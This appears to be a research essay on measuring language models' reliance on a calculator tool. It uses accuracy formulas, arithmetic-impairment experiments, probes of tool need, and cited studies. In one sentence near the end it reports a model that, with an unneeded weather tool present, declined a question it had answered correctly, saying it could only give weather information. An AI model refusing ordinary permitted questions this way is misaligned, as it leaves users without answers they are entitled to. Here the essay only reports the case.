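|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 38.2 | 44.9 | 41 | 56 |
| TriviaQA | 55.8 | 61.7 | 38 | 49 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 80.6 | 84.8 | 34 | 47 |

The model with almost no factual memory did better with the search tool than the standard model did, and used it more. But these scores can't show how much the standard model relies on search. Cohen and colleagues tested recall on different questions from the ones in the table, so we don't have either model's score on the table's questions without the tool. They also compared two separately trained models, not one model before and after damage. Training without names seems to have made the model better at using documents, since it also scored higher when the researchers supplied the relevant text.

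The score on Natural Questions is also puzzling. If the model knew almost none of the answers to the 44% of questions it didn't search for, it must have got about 80% of the others right to score 44.9% overall. Yet it got only 44.9% right when a program retrieved passages for every question. Either the model searched mainly when a search would succeed, or it answered more questions from memory than its LAMA score suggests.

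The higher search rate is the most relevant result for a calculator test. A model that has lost an ability may use its tools differently, which would make the four scores harder to interpret.

### A simple model of the four scores

A small formula shows what the four scores should look like. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. Suppose that each problem needs one calculation, and let

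- $f$ be the probability that the model formulates the problem correctly,
- $c$ be its call rate, the share of calculations that it sends to the calculator,
- $t$ be the probability that it ends up with the right number after calling the calculator with the right expression,
- $a$ be the probability that its internal arithmetic gives the right number.

A correct answer requires a correct formulation and then a correct result by one of two routes, so

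$$\text{accuracy} = f\,[\,ct + (1-c)\,a\,]$$

Without the calculator, $c$ is zero and accuracy is simply $fa$.

Now suppose the impairment lowers internal arithmetic from $a$ to $a'$ and changes nothing else. The drops in accuracy without and with the calculator are

$$D_{\text{without}} = f(a-a'), \qquad D_{\text{with}} = f(1-c)(a-a')$$

The second drop is smaller because the impairment affects only the calculations that the model does itself. Dividing one drop by the other cancels both $f$ and the loss of arithmetic, which leaves

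$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{with}}}{D_{\text{without}}} = c$$

The experimenter can therefore use accuracy alone, without reading transcripts, to estimate the share of calculations that go through the calculator. The value of $t$ doesn't matter as long as the impairment doesn't change it.

For example, a model might have $f = 0.9$, $c = 0.7$ and $t = 0.98$, and the impairment might lower $a$ from 0.95 to 0.10.

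| | Without calculator | With calculator | Calculator gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.855 | 0.874 | 0.019 |
| Impaired | 0.090 | 0.644 | 0.554 |
| Drop | 0.765 | 0.230 | |

The estimate is 1 − 0.230/0.765, or 0.70, which matches the call rate.

The impairment needs to be strong, because the formula divides by the drop without the calculator. If sampling error makes the drop with the calculator 3 points too large, the estimate here changes by only 0.04. If the impairment had only lowered $a$ from 0.95 to 0.85, the same error would change the estimate by 0.33.

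### Why the intact model's calculator gain is so small

In the example, the calculator adds only 1.9 percentage points to the intact model's accuracy, even though 70% of the calculations go through it. The formula for the gain explains this:

$$\text{calculator gain} = fc\,(t-a)$$

The calculator is right 98% of the time and the model 95% of the time, so switching from one to the other hardly changes the score. Similarly, Wu and colleagues say that a tool can't improve a model's score on a single problem that the model can solve perfectly by itself.

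A small gain can also mean that the model hardly uses the calculator, which can't be determined from the gain alone. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark for models that operate websites, offered a web-based calculator for 215 tasks involving calculation. Overall performance barely changed. GPT-5 almost never used the calculator, while Claude Sonnet 4 used it fairly often, including for sums simple enough to do without one.

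Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, found direct evidence that a calculator's result can matter on problems that the model could have solved without it. They gave three models GSM8K word problems, most with irrelevant sentences added, in several conditions, including one with a working calculator and one with a calculator that the model could call but that returned nothing useful. In 780 cases, GPT-4.1-mini was right with the working calculator and wrong with the other. In 744 of those (95%), it was also right when it had no calculator and wrote out its reasoning. The shares for the two Qwen3 models were 90% and 94%.

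In some cases, the model used the calculator's result when it called the calculator, but could also get the answer without it. The intact model is right in these cases with or without the calculator, so they add nothing to the measured gain from having one. If an impairment removed the model's own arithmetic, the same cases would produce a large gain.

Comparing weaker and stronger models can have a similar effect to impairing one model. *AgentHop* (2026) tested 19 models on questions about scientific papers, with and without tools. Among the models that gave valid answers without tools, the weaker ones gained more from tools, as the formula predicts for a lower $a$. But weak and strong models also differ in how well they formulate problems and use tools, whereas an impairment is meant to change only $a$.

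### Calls whose results the model ignores

The formula so far assumes that a model uses the result of every call, but Xu and colleagues' "Tool Ignored" cases show that models sometimes don't. If the model uses only a share $u$ of the results and otherwise gives the number from its own arithmetic, the impairment also affects some of the calculations it sent to the calculator, and the estimate becomes $cu$ instead of $c$. With a call rate of $c = 0.70$ and $u = 0.8$, the estimate would be 0.56.

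The test has the advantage of measuring how often the model uses the calculator's results, not just how often it calls the calculator. If two models both call the calculator every time, but one always copies the result and the other always ignores it, their estimates are 1 and 0. An experimenter can also compare the estimate with the call logs. If the logs show calls for 70% of calculations but the estimate from the scores is 0.56, the model probably called the calculator for 14% of its calculations and then answered from its own arithmetic.

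### When the impairment changes more than arithmetic

The word "probably" is necessary because the estimate is correct only if the impairment does not change $f$, $c$ or $t$. The table shows what happens to the example when the impairment changes at least one of them. In every row, $a$ falls from 0.95 to 0.10, and the intact model's scores stay at 0.855 and 0.874.

| Other changes | Impaired, without calculator | Impaired, with calculator | Estimate |
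|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.090 | 0.644 | 0.70 |
| Call rate rises to 0.95 | 0.090 | 0.842 | 0.96 |
| Formulation falls to 0.60 | 0.060 | 0.430 | 0.44 |
| Correct use of the tool falls to 0.70 | 0.090 | 0.468 | 0.47 |
| Call rate rises to 0.86 and formulation falls to 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.643 | 0.70 |

If the impaired model calls the calculator more often, as the model in Cohen and colleagues' experiment did with search, the estimate is too high for the intact model. A value of 0.96 is close to the impaired model's call rate of 0.95, but it poorly describes the intact model, which did 30% of the sums itself.

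Damage to formulation has the opposite effect, making the model appear to rely on the calculator less than it did, because the calculator can't restore the lost accuracy. An edit like MathNeuro, which Christ and colleagues designed to isolate mathematical reasoning as a whole, is likely to cause this error.

The choice of problems used to locate the arithmetic components can also lead the impairment to harm the model's ability to set up calculations. *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* compared the attention heads that matter for GSM8K word problems with those that matter for plain arithmetic. Six heads mattered for both and attended to numbers and operators, while four mattered only for the word problems and attended to the text. Switching off all ten would probably harm the model's ability to set up calculations as well as carry them out. An overall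 language score might not reveal this. In the same paper, switching off the key heads in LLaMA2-7B lowered its score on humanities questions only from 42.9% to 42.6%, but those questions don't require the model to set up a calculation.

In the last row of the table, the impaired model is worse at formulation and calls the calculator more often than the intact model. These two errors cancel almost exactly, so an estimate that matches the intact model's logged call rate does not prove that the impairment affected only arithmetic.

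The calculator can also change how a model reasons. *From Proof to Program* (2025) describes models that reach the right answer to a competition problem but skip essential logical steps when they can run code. If the calculator lowered $f$ by a tenth in both the intact and the impaired model, the scores with the calculator would be 0.787 and 0.580, and the estimate would rise from 0.70 to 0.73. The model would look slightly more reliant only because the calculator had made it worse at setting up problems.

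### Telling the cases apart

We can answer part of the question by logging the model's calls to the calculator. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), a study of training methods, gives a workable rule for sorting answers. The model either writes the word CALCULATOR followed by an expression, or solves the problem directly and ends with a number. A program counts an answer of the first kind as a call, and the call as correct if the expression's value equals the right answer. The share of answers that are calls gives $c$, and the share of calls that are correct gives $f$ for the problems the model sent to the calculator.

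As in the formulation test, checking only the value might give credit to a model that worked out 136 itself and sent "136" to the calculator. Requiring the expression to contain an operation would prevent that.

The same study shows that the call rate depends on the prompt as well as the model. The Gemma-3 model that the researchers were training never called the calculator when given the instructions for the Qwen3 models, so they wrote different instructions for the Gemma-3 models. The intact and impaired models must therefore have exactly the same prompt in a calculator test.

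In the study, the calculator's result automatically becomes the answer, so the model has no chance to ignore or miscopy it. In an ordinary conversation it does, and the logs of calls don't measure $t$. This is where a calculator that returns nothing helps. If the model doesn't calculate the answer itself after an empty result, every problem it sends to the calculator fails. The difference between its accuracy with the real calculator and with the empty one is then

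$$f\,[\,ct + (1-c)\,a\,] - f(1-c)\,a = fct$$

Dividing this by the logged values of $f$ and $c$ gives $t$. The table shows what an experimenter would find for the impaired model in the first four cases above.

| Other changes | Logged call rate | Correct expressions among calls | Real minus empty calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.617 |
| Call rate rises | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.838 |
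| Formulation falls | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.412 |
| Correct use of the tool falls | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.441 |

The four scores gave estimates of 0.44 and 0.47 for the last two cases, which made them hard to tell apart. They are easy to tell apart by the expressions the model sends to the calculator. In one case it sends the wrong sums, and in the other it sends the right sums but does not use the results properly.

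An impaired model might respond to an empty result by calculating the answer itself, but this would change little, because its own arithmetic is right only 10% of the time. It would matter much more for an intact model. If the calculator returned empty results, the example model would score 0.855 if it always did the arithmetic itself and 0.257 if it never did.

Zhang and colleagues' models did not recover well. Qwen3-4B scored 85.4% with no calculator, 30.6% with the empty one and 52.1% with the real one. The real calculator raised accuracy by 21.5 points over the empty one, but the model still scored 33.3 points lower than with no calculator, because calling the tool reduced accuracy by more than the calculator's results restored. An experimenter who ran only the usual two conditions, no calculator and the real one, would wrongly conclude that the calculator's results were worthless.

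An empty or useless tool does not always do so much harm. Bellam (2026), in *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*, gave nine models extra tools for finding the part of a program that needs changing. In a placebo condition, the tools looked identical but returned random pieces of code. For most models, accuracy with the placebo was about the same as without the extra tools, but it was 2.0 points lower for Qwen3-1.7B and 4.4 points lower for Gemma 4 E2B. The nine models could still search the code by other means, which may be why the placebo did less harm than the empty calculator. Measuring how much a useless tool distracts a model therefore requires testing that model before and after the impairment.

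Bellam also measured something close to $t$ directly, by placing the right line of code in the results of a search that the model had not requested. Qwen3-1.7B turned this hint into a correct answer about a fifth as often as Qwen3-32B did, and Qwen3-4B about three fifths as often. An equivalent test for a calculator would put a finished call and its correct result in the transcript. Another check is to require a call on every problem, as Wu and colleagues do in one condition. Accuracy then equals $ft$ whatever the model's usual call rate. In the example, accuracy would stay at 0.882 if the impairment had only damaged arithmetic or raised the call rate, but would fall to 0.588 if formulation had dropped to 0.60.

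All of these measurements are also worth taking on a matched control, a model with random neurons switched off. If that model also called the calculator more often, the increase would not be a response to losing arithmetic.

### Reading the four scores

Real scores will rarely fall neatly into "high" and "low", but the extreme patterns are useful to know.

| Intact, without | Intact, with | Impaired, without | Impaired, with | What it suggests |
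|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | High | The calculator's results are enough for correct answers |
| High | High | Low | Low | The model doesn't call, sends wrong expressions or doesn't use the results |
| High | High | High | High | The impairment failed, so the test can't measure reliance |
| High | Low | Low | Low | The calculator disrupts even the intact model |
| Low | High | Low | High | The model already needed the calculator, so the impairment adds little |
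| Low | Low | Low | Low | The model can't formulate these problems or can't use the calculator |

The second pattern has causes that lead to opposite conclusions. If the example model never called the calculator, and so never relied on it, it would score 0.09 with the calculator available after the impairment. If it still called the calculator 70% of the time but the impairment had reduced formulation to 0.10, it would score 0.07. In that case, it may have relied on the calculator heavily and lost the ability to formulate calculations for it. *AgentHop* draws the same distinction for models with research tools, where a weak result can reflect a lack of knowledge or a failure to use the tools, and the tools can repair only the lack of knowledge.

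Even the first pattern, the clearest sign of reliance, doesn't show whether the model uses the calculator to find answers or to check them. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 133 research-level problems, with and without SageMath, a program for advanced mathematics. Every model solved more problems with SageMath, by an average of 9.7 percentage points, but the strong models used it mainly to check solutions they had already worked out.

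A model might do each sum itself and use the calculator's result only when the two differ. While its arithmetic is intact, nearly all its answers come from its own work. After the impairment, it replaces its wrong answers with the calculator's, and accuracy recovers. Its four scores, intact and impaired, with and without the calculator, would look just like those of a model that copies every result without doing any sums. So recovery shows that the model can use the calculator when its own arithmetic fails, but not that it was getting its answers from the calculator before the impairment.

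### Why the choice between tool and reasoning is a false one

A model's success can't be divided into a share from the tool and a share from reasoning, because $f$ multiplies everything else in the formula. The impaired model in the example scores 0.644 with the calculator. Removing the calculator lowers that score by 86%, and removing the model's ability to formulate problems would lower it by 100%. These reductions add up to 186% because nearly every success needs both the calculator and a correctly formulated problem.

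In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), researchers let two models solve a problem by writing and running a program. They then left the working program and its output in view, but told the models they could no longer run code. The models could not carry out the program's method themselves. Their accuracy on further attempts was at most 0.4%, close to chance, even when they could revise their answers.

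Countdown, the number puzzle used in *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), shows the opposite limit. The model gets three or four numbers and must combine all of them into an expression that equals a target. It can use a calculator to check whether an expression works, but it has to come up with the expression itself.

The calculator test is narrower. It measures how often a right answer depends on the calculator's result once the model has set up the problem correctly, provided the impairment hasn't affected the model's ability to set up problems.

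### Problems with several calculations

Most GSM8K problems need more than one calculation, and a single mistake usually spoils the answer. Suppose a problem needs $k$ calculations, each with the same chance of success, and assume that errors are independent. That assumption is convenient but may well be false, since a model that gets one sum with large numbers wrong is probably more likely to get the next one wrong too. Accuracy is then

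$$f\,[\,ct + (1-c)\,a\,]^k$$

The table applies this to the original example, in which the impairment changes only $a$.

| Calculations | Intact, without | Intact, with | Impaired, without | Impaired, with | Simple estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.855 | 0.874 | 0.090 | 0.644 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.812 | 0.849 | 0.009 | 0.461 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.733 | 0.800 | 0.0001 | 0.237 | 0.23 |

The model sends 70% of its calculations to the calculator in every row, but the simple estimate falls to 0.23 for problems with four calculations. This is because the impaired model needs to get all four right, and in about three quarters of these problems it does at least one without the calculator.

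The correction is to divide each score by $f$ and take the $k$th root, which gives the chance of success on a single calculation. Comparing those chances gives 0.70 again. But the impaired model without a calculator would solve only about one four-step problem in 11,000, so a test of a few hundred problems would almost certainly record zero. The experimenter therefore has to measure $a$ on single sums, and $f$ by asking for expressions only.

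The correction also depends on how the calls are spread. The table's figures apply when the model decides separately for each calculation whether to use the calculator. Suppose instead that it sends everything to the calculator on 70% of problems, perhaps as one long expression, and does everything itself on the rest. The accuracy with the calculator is then $f[ct + (1-c)a^k]$. With four calculations, the intact model scores 0.837 and the impaired one 0.617. The simple estimate is 0.70, which is already correct, so taking roots would make it wrong.

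Experimenters need to record which steps each call covers, not just whether the model used the calculator on a problem. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B made an average of 1.05 calls per problem, and in 70% of its failures it had made too few successful calls for the calculation the problem required. A model that sends one of four steps to the calculator and does the other three itself has a call rate of 25%, even if it makes a call on every problem.

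## Does a model with impaired arithmetic know that it should call the calculator?

Suppose two impaired models set up word problems equally well but can no longer add. One sends every sum to the calculator, while the other keeps writing down its own wrong results. The first will score much higher. In the worked example of the four scores, increasing the call rate from 0.70 to 0.95 raised the impaired model's score from 0.644 to 0.842. An experimenter who sees a low score therefore needs to know whether the model detected that its arithmetic was impaired.

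Several studies have examined how intact models decide when to call a tool, and whether they notice wrong sums.

### Need, stated need and calls

For each problem, Wu and colleagues compared whether a model could solve it unaided, whether it said it needed help when asked, and whether it called the calculator when it had one. Besides GSM-Hard, they used two sets of 1,000 bare calculations. One contains products of two to seven numbers, each with up to four digits, and the other contains squares of numbers with 4 to 40 digits. The table shows how often five of the models chose to call the calculator, in percent, with their scores in brackets.

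| Model | GSM-Hard | Products | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31 (65) | 61 (100) | 97 (99) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63 (61) | 97 (100) | 100 (100) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 56 (59) | 100 (100) | 100 (95) |
| Mistral-3.1-24B | 5 (51) | 11 (29) | 56 (35) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97 (2) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) |

Most of the models call more often on the sets with harder arithmetic, so they respond to something about the problem. But they are poor judges of individual problems. GPT-OSS-120B called on 61% of the products, yet it still scored 91% when a controller allowed it to call on only 4% of them, so most of its calls were unnecessary. Mistral erred in both directions on the squares. The calculator would have corrected 656 of its answers, but it made no call on 305 of those, and it called on 204 problems where the calculator did not help. (A note elsewhere in the paper puts the number of correctable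 answers at one. Only 656 fits the reported score and call rate.)

Requiring a model to call the calculator on every problem can make it less accurate. When the researchers did this with Llama-3.2-3B on GSM-Hard, 10 of its wrong answers became right and 219 of its right answers became wrong. On the products, none of its wrong answers became right and 166 of its right answers became wrong.

Mistral had a milder version of the same problem. The controller was a small classifier that predicted from a model's activations whether the model would fail unaided. When the classifier decided which GSM-Hard problems to send to the calculator, Mistral's call rate rose from 5% to 43% and its score fell from 51% to 43%. An impaired model might also call the calculator more often without benefiting, if it was never good at using the results.

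Asking a model whether it needs help does not reliably show whether it will call the calculator. GPT-5.5 rarely reported needing help on GSM-Hard, and it sometimes called the calculator after reporting that it needed none.

### The "knowing-doing gap"

Cheng, Fan and colleagues looked inside the models for a signal that they needed a tool. They first checked whether each model called the tool when it needed to, judging need from the model's runs without the tool. Calls did not match need on 26.5% of arithmetic problems for Qwen3-4B, the best of the four models, and on 54.0% for Llama-3.2-3B, the worst.

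They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read one property from a model's activations. If $h$ is the list of activations at some layer and position, the probe learns a list of weights $w$ and a number $b$, and estimates the probability of the property as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

A probe's weights $w$ define a direction, and the further the activations lie along it, the higher the probe's estimate. One probe predicted whether the model needed the calculator, and another predicted whether the model would call it. Both worked reasonably well on arithmetic, using activations recorded before the model wrote anything.

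If the model based its calls on the need signal, the two directions should be similar. The researchers measured this with the cosine similarity,

$$\cos(w_{\text{need}}, w_{\text{call}}) = \frac{w_{\text{need}}^\top w_{\text{call}}}{\lVert w_{\text{need}}\rVert\,\lVert w_{\text{call}}\rVert}$$

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In the Qwen models the similarity was fairly high in some middle layers, but it fell close to zero in the late layers at the last position of the question, where the model settles its next word. In Llama-3.1-70B it was −0.018 at the final layer. Moving the activations towards "needed" at that point hardly moves them towards "call".

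The signal is useful even if the model doesn't act on it. On held-out arithmetic problems, the researchers forced a call whenever the probe predicted that the model needed the calculator and blocked calls otherwise. Mismatches fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues conclude that in most mismatches, the model knows whether it needs the tool but fails to act on that knowledge. Saying that the model "knows" this is generous, because the researchers trained the probe on thousands of examples of the model's own successes and failures, and the model may never use the information that the probe extracts. Their method also favours their conclusion. They count a mismatch as a failure to act whenever the probe correctly classified whether the model needed the tool, so a more accurate probe increases the share of mismatches counted this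 way. Finding the two signals along directions at right angles doesn't prove that they are unrelated, since activations along different directions can still rise and fall together.

They also asked the models outright whether they needed a tool before letting them solve the problem. The replies agreed poorly with actual need, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.23 on arithmetic, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On 49% of the arithmetic problems, being asked also made Qwen3-8B reverse its decision about whether to call the tool.

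### Does the signal follow ability or the size of the numbers?

The need signal could track which sums the model gets right, or it could follow a rule of thumb, such as "long numbers are hard", that happens to match the model's ability. The two are difficult to tell apart in an intact model because they nearly always agree. Impairment separates them, because 20 + 20 is still easy by the rule of thumb even when the model can no longer add.

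*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* deliberately varies the difficulty of its tasks. Its easy calculator problems use numbers from 2 to 40, its medium ones mostly numbers from 80 to 900, and its hard ones numbers from a billion to a trillion. Without tools, six models solved an average of 69% of the easy tasks, 54% of the medium ones and 16% of the hard ones. These averages cover both the calculator problems and the benchmark's 14 other kinds of single-step task, such as looking up facts and tracing code.

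The models called tools too often when given no advice about using them. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks, and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482. A prompt describing tools as expensive cut Qwen3-4B's calls over the whole test from 2,118 to 484, but its accuracy fell by 18.5 points because it also skipped calls it needed. For each one-call reduction in the average number of calls per task, accuracy fell by 17 points on easy tasks and 42 points on hard ones.

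Some Qwen models became more selective about calling tools when told to reason first about whether they needed one. Llama-3.1-8B, given the same instruction, wrote that it intended to call a tool but then failed to produce a valid call, and its accuracy dropped from 79.5% to 31.2%. A model with impaired arithmetic might likewise recognise its impairment and still fail to call the calculator.

A linear probe again predicted need well. Given one task that the model failed unaided and one that it solved, the probe ranked the failed task higher 89–96% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers also trained a probe on Qwen3-4B using only the labels "easy" and "hard", with no information about what the model could do. When they used each probe to steer the model's calls, at similar rates of just under one call per two tasks, the model scored 84.8% with the need probe and 82.2% with the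 difficulty probe. Difficulty alone therefore provided most of the benefit, and the researchers acknowledge that the need probe may depend on surface cues.

There is some evidence on the other side, because the need probe also worked within each difficulty level, where its ranking was right 83–96% of the time. That can't come from telling easy tasks from hard ones, but it could still come from recognising the kind of task, since each level mixes 15 kinds and a model may be much better at some than at others.

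### Computing a sum and checking one

A model that doesn't foresee its mistakes might still notice them afterwards and turn to the calculator. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied how four small models detect errors in very simple solutions. A typical solution adds 5 and 8 apples, states the sum and then gives the final answer. The researchers put a wrong number in the sum, in the final answer or in both, and the model had to judge whether the solution was valid.

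When only one of the two results was wrong, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", the models' average accuracy ranged from about 60% to 99%. When both were 16, all four models had great difficulty, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B was right only 12% of the time. Yet every model could do the addition correctly in every case.

The way the models check their answers explains this. Bertolazzi and colleagues found attention heads in the lower and middle layers that compare the digits of the stated sum with those of the final answer. They call these consistency heads, because the heads respond to whether the two numbers match, even if the sum is wrong. The models do their own addition mostly in higher layers, and a probe could read the correct result only there, so the check is over before the right answer is available.

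To test this explanation, the researchers took Qwen-2.5-1.5B's activations from layer 22, which contain the result, and added them to layer 1 at the next digit. Accuracy on the solutions with two matching errors rose by around 81 points. So the model could use its own arithmetic to check a sum, but ordinarily it didn't. These results cover single-digit additions in models with fewer than four billion weights, and larger models that write out long checks of their work may do better.

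Signs of an error are nonetheless present inside a model at the moment it makes one. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B three-digit additions and read its activations at the equals sign. This model writes one digit at a time, so they concentrated on the first digit of the result. In the later layers the activations for the different first digits, which ran from 2 to 9 in these sums, are arranged roughly in a circle, and one of their probes uses this shape. It multiplies the activations $x$ by two learned lists of weights to get a point on a plane, and converts the point's angle into a digit:

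$$\theta = \text{atan2}(w_1^\top x,\; w_2^\top x), \qquad \text{digit} = \frac{10\,\theta}{2\pi}$$

An angle of 4.4 radians, for instance, gives 7.0. The researchers trained one such probe to predict the digit the model was about to write and another to predict the correct digit. For the hundreds digit of 327 + 471, which is 798, the first might give 8 and the second 7. If the probes disagree, the model is probably about to make a mistake. Such detectors were right more than 90% of the time on a set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers.

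The second probe seems to depend on work that the model has done, rather than having learned to add. The two numbers in the sum were readable as early as layer 5, but the result became readable only much later. Detectors trained on bare sums were also about 85% accurate on the steps of written solutions to word problems.

Sun and colleagues then used a detector to flag suspicious steps, of which 178 were wrong and 22 were right. When told that a step looked suspicious and asked to redo it, the model corrected at most 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%). Detecting an error is of little use if the model can only try the same sum again, and a calculator would help in those cases.

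### What an impaired model might do

All these results come from models whose arithmetic was not deliberately impaired, so any conclusions about an impaired model are inferences and could be wrong.

The impaired model will probably call the calculator about as often as before. It usually decides whether to call before attempting the sum, using only the question and the habits it learned in training. Switching off arithmetic neurons in the later layers changes neither. If the model's signal that it needs the calculator mostly reflects the size of the numbers and the kind of problem, the impaired model will still treat 20 + 20 as a sum it can do on its own.

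The impaired model would probably not detect the wrong result either. The consistency heads that Bertolazzi and colleagues found are in earlier layers than most of the arithmetic, so impairing the later layers might well leave them working. But they would detect no error as long as the model copied its wrong sum into the rest of the solution. Transplanted activations allowed Qwen-2.5-1.5B to compare the stated sum with its own calculation, but that comparison wouldn't help if the calculation were wrong too.

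The internal signs of error might also disappear. Sun and colleagues' detectors work because a model that is about to write a wrong answer still contains some information about the correct one. A strong impairment could remove that information along with the ability to do arithmetic. But a damaged model may spread its probability over many numbers instead of favouring one, and it might have learned to call a tool when that happens. A model that writes out its steps could also detect an absurd result, such as a total smaller than one of its parts, and then call the calculator.

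This prediction is compatible with the finding that Cohen and colleagues' model without factual knowledge searched more often than the standard one. That model formed its habits without ever having the knowledge, whereas an impaired model loses its arithmetic after its habits have formed. Fine-tuning the impaired model with a calculator available would make the two cases more similar, because the model could then learn its new limits.

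Some models would recover without detecting the damage. Qwen3-30B-IT already calls the calculator for every product, so destroying its arithmetic might hardly affect its score on that set. A high call rate after an impairment suggests that the model has detected the damage only if the rate was lower before.

### An experiment that would settle it

The experiment needs three versions of one model: an intact one, an impaired one and a matched control. Each gets the same sums, with a calculator available and no instruction about when to use it. The sums should use numbers ranging from below 40 to above a billion, with several sizes in between. The intact model should rarely call the calculator on small sums, so that its call rate has room to rise when its arithmetic is impaired.

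The experimenter has to measure each version's need for the calculator separately, with the same number of unaided runs, because the number of runs affects the result. When Cheng, Fan and colleagues raised it from 5 to 15, the average share of arithmetic problems that counted as needing the calculator rose from 26% to 35%. The experimenter should not ask the model whether it needs help in the conversation where it decides whether to call the calculator, since the question alone can change that decision.

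The table gives invented call rates, in percent, for the two main possibilities.

| Version | Numbers from 2 to 40 | Numbers from 80 to 900 | Numbers above a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 10 | 50 | 95 |
| Impaired, calls according to how hard the sum looks | 10 | 50 | 95 |
| Impaired, calls according to what it can still do | 95 | 95 | 95 |

The small sums matter most, because the intact model can do them and the impaired one can't. On the largest numbers, both versions need the calculator, so the expected call rate is the same whether or not the impaired model knows its arithmetic is worse. With about 200 small sums per version, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the call rate from 10% to 20%.

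The experimenter can compare any rise in calculator calls with the matched control, and can also offer the model a search tool for factual questions. If the impairment made all tool calls more likely, the model would also search more often, even though its knowledge of facts is unharmed.

The experimenter then repeats everything with one added sentence telling the model that its arithmetic is unreliable. If the impaired model rarely calls the calculator on small sums without the warning but nearly always does with it, the model can evidently use the tool but lacked any sign that its sums were wrong. If the warning has no effect, the model may be ignoring it or may have lost the ability to write a call. The earlier checks on tool calls should reveal the second problem. The experimenter should also give the intact model the same warning, although it is false for that model, because prompts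 can change call rates whether or not a model needs the tool. Without this comparison, the experimenter couldn't tell whether the warning had more effect on the impaired model.

Recording when each call happens is also worthwhile. A call before the model has written any result suggests that it predicted it would fail, while a call just after a wrong result suggests that it detected the error from something about the result.

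Probes could show whether the internal signal changes even if the calculator calls do not. The experimenter would train a need probe on the intact model and apply it to the impaired model on the same sums. If the probe's estimates of need for 20 + 20 stay low while the model now fails that sum, the probe was responding to how the problem looks. A rise would be harder to interpret, because the impairment might have accidentally shifted the activations along the probe's direction. The experimenter would again need to compare the result with the matched control.

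The clearest test would be to impair a model's addition without affecting its multiplication, if researchers could do that. 12 + 7 would then be harder for the model than 12 × 7, the reverse of the usual order. If it still sent multiplications to the calculator and did additions itself, it would be following a rule about which problems are hard for models in general, regardless of which ones it could still do.

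## What do removing, disabling or falsifying the calculator show instead?

Impairing a model's arithmetic requires access to its weights or activations, and the impaired model then needs a long series of checks. Interfering with the calculator is usually much easier. An experimenter can remove it, make it return nothing or a wrong number, or stop the model from calling it, all without changing the model's own arithmetic.

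### Removing the calculator

Removing the calculator measures the calculator gain. A capable model can use the calculator for most of its sums and still gain almost nothing from it, as in the worked example of the four scores.

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on GSM8K with and without a tool for running Python code. They counted a problem as simple for a model if the model solved it without the tool in at least four of eight attempts, and as complex otherwise. The table shows accuracy in percent and the average number of tool calls per problem for five of the models.

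| Model | Simple, without tool | Simple, with tool | Calls | Complex, without tool | Complex, with tool | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3 | 95.0 | 0.10 | 11.2 | 17.0 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.3 | 94.2 | 0.98 | 9.0 | 20.1 | 1.26 |
| Gemini 3 | 98.0 | 86.5 | 0.86 | 11.9 | 62.9 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 98.5 | 97.1 | 1.47 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 1.58 |
| ReTool-32B | 98.1 | 91.8 | 3.09 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 2.90 |

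On simple problems, GPT-5.2 lost 4 points and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 5, although DeepSeek-V3.2 called the tool about ten times as often. The change in score is therefore a very poor measure of how much a model uses the tool on problems it can solve alone.

Part of the loss on simple problems comes from the way the researchers sorted them. A problem that a model solves about half the time can be placed in the simple group after a lucky set of attempts, so the model would probably score a little lower on that group in a second unaided set. But this can't explain the largest losses, such as Llama-3.2-3B's fall from 88.6% to 39.4%.

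Harder problems leave more room for a gain. In *TIDE-Bench*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-4B solved 81% of GSM8K without tools, so they kept only the 500 most difficult problems. The model still solved 55% of those. Some of the remaining problems are probably difficult because the model can't work out what to calculate, and a calculator won't help with that. The filter also discards many of the problems that the model can solve alone, which matter most for measuring reliance.

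An average can also hide large changes in both directions. If a calculator corrects 100 answers and makes 100 others wrong, the average gain is zero. *When Tools Get in the Way* tracks individual questions to find such changes. Of 2,945 questions that models answered correctly at first, they answered 1,056 incorrectly when an unnecessary tool was available, often without calling it. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite correctly identified an anemometer, but with the tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information.

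### The cost of the calling format

Zhang and colleagues split the calculator gain into parts by adding one element of tool use at a time. They started with an ordinary chain of thought and no calculator, then put the prompt into the format used for tool calls, still without a calculator. Next they added the empty calculator, and finally the working one. The table shows percent accuracy on their GSM8K problems.

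| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calculator | 85.4 | 91.4 | 90.7 |
| Calling format only | 84.8 | 78.6 | 86.8 |
| Empty calculator | 30.6 | 50.9 | 48.8 |
| Working calculator | 52.1 | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| Calculator that returns the final answer | 89.2 | 93.4 | 82.2 |

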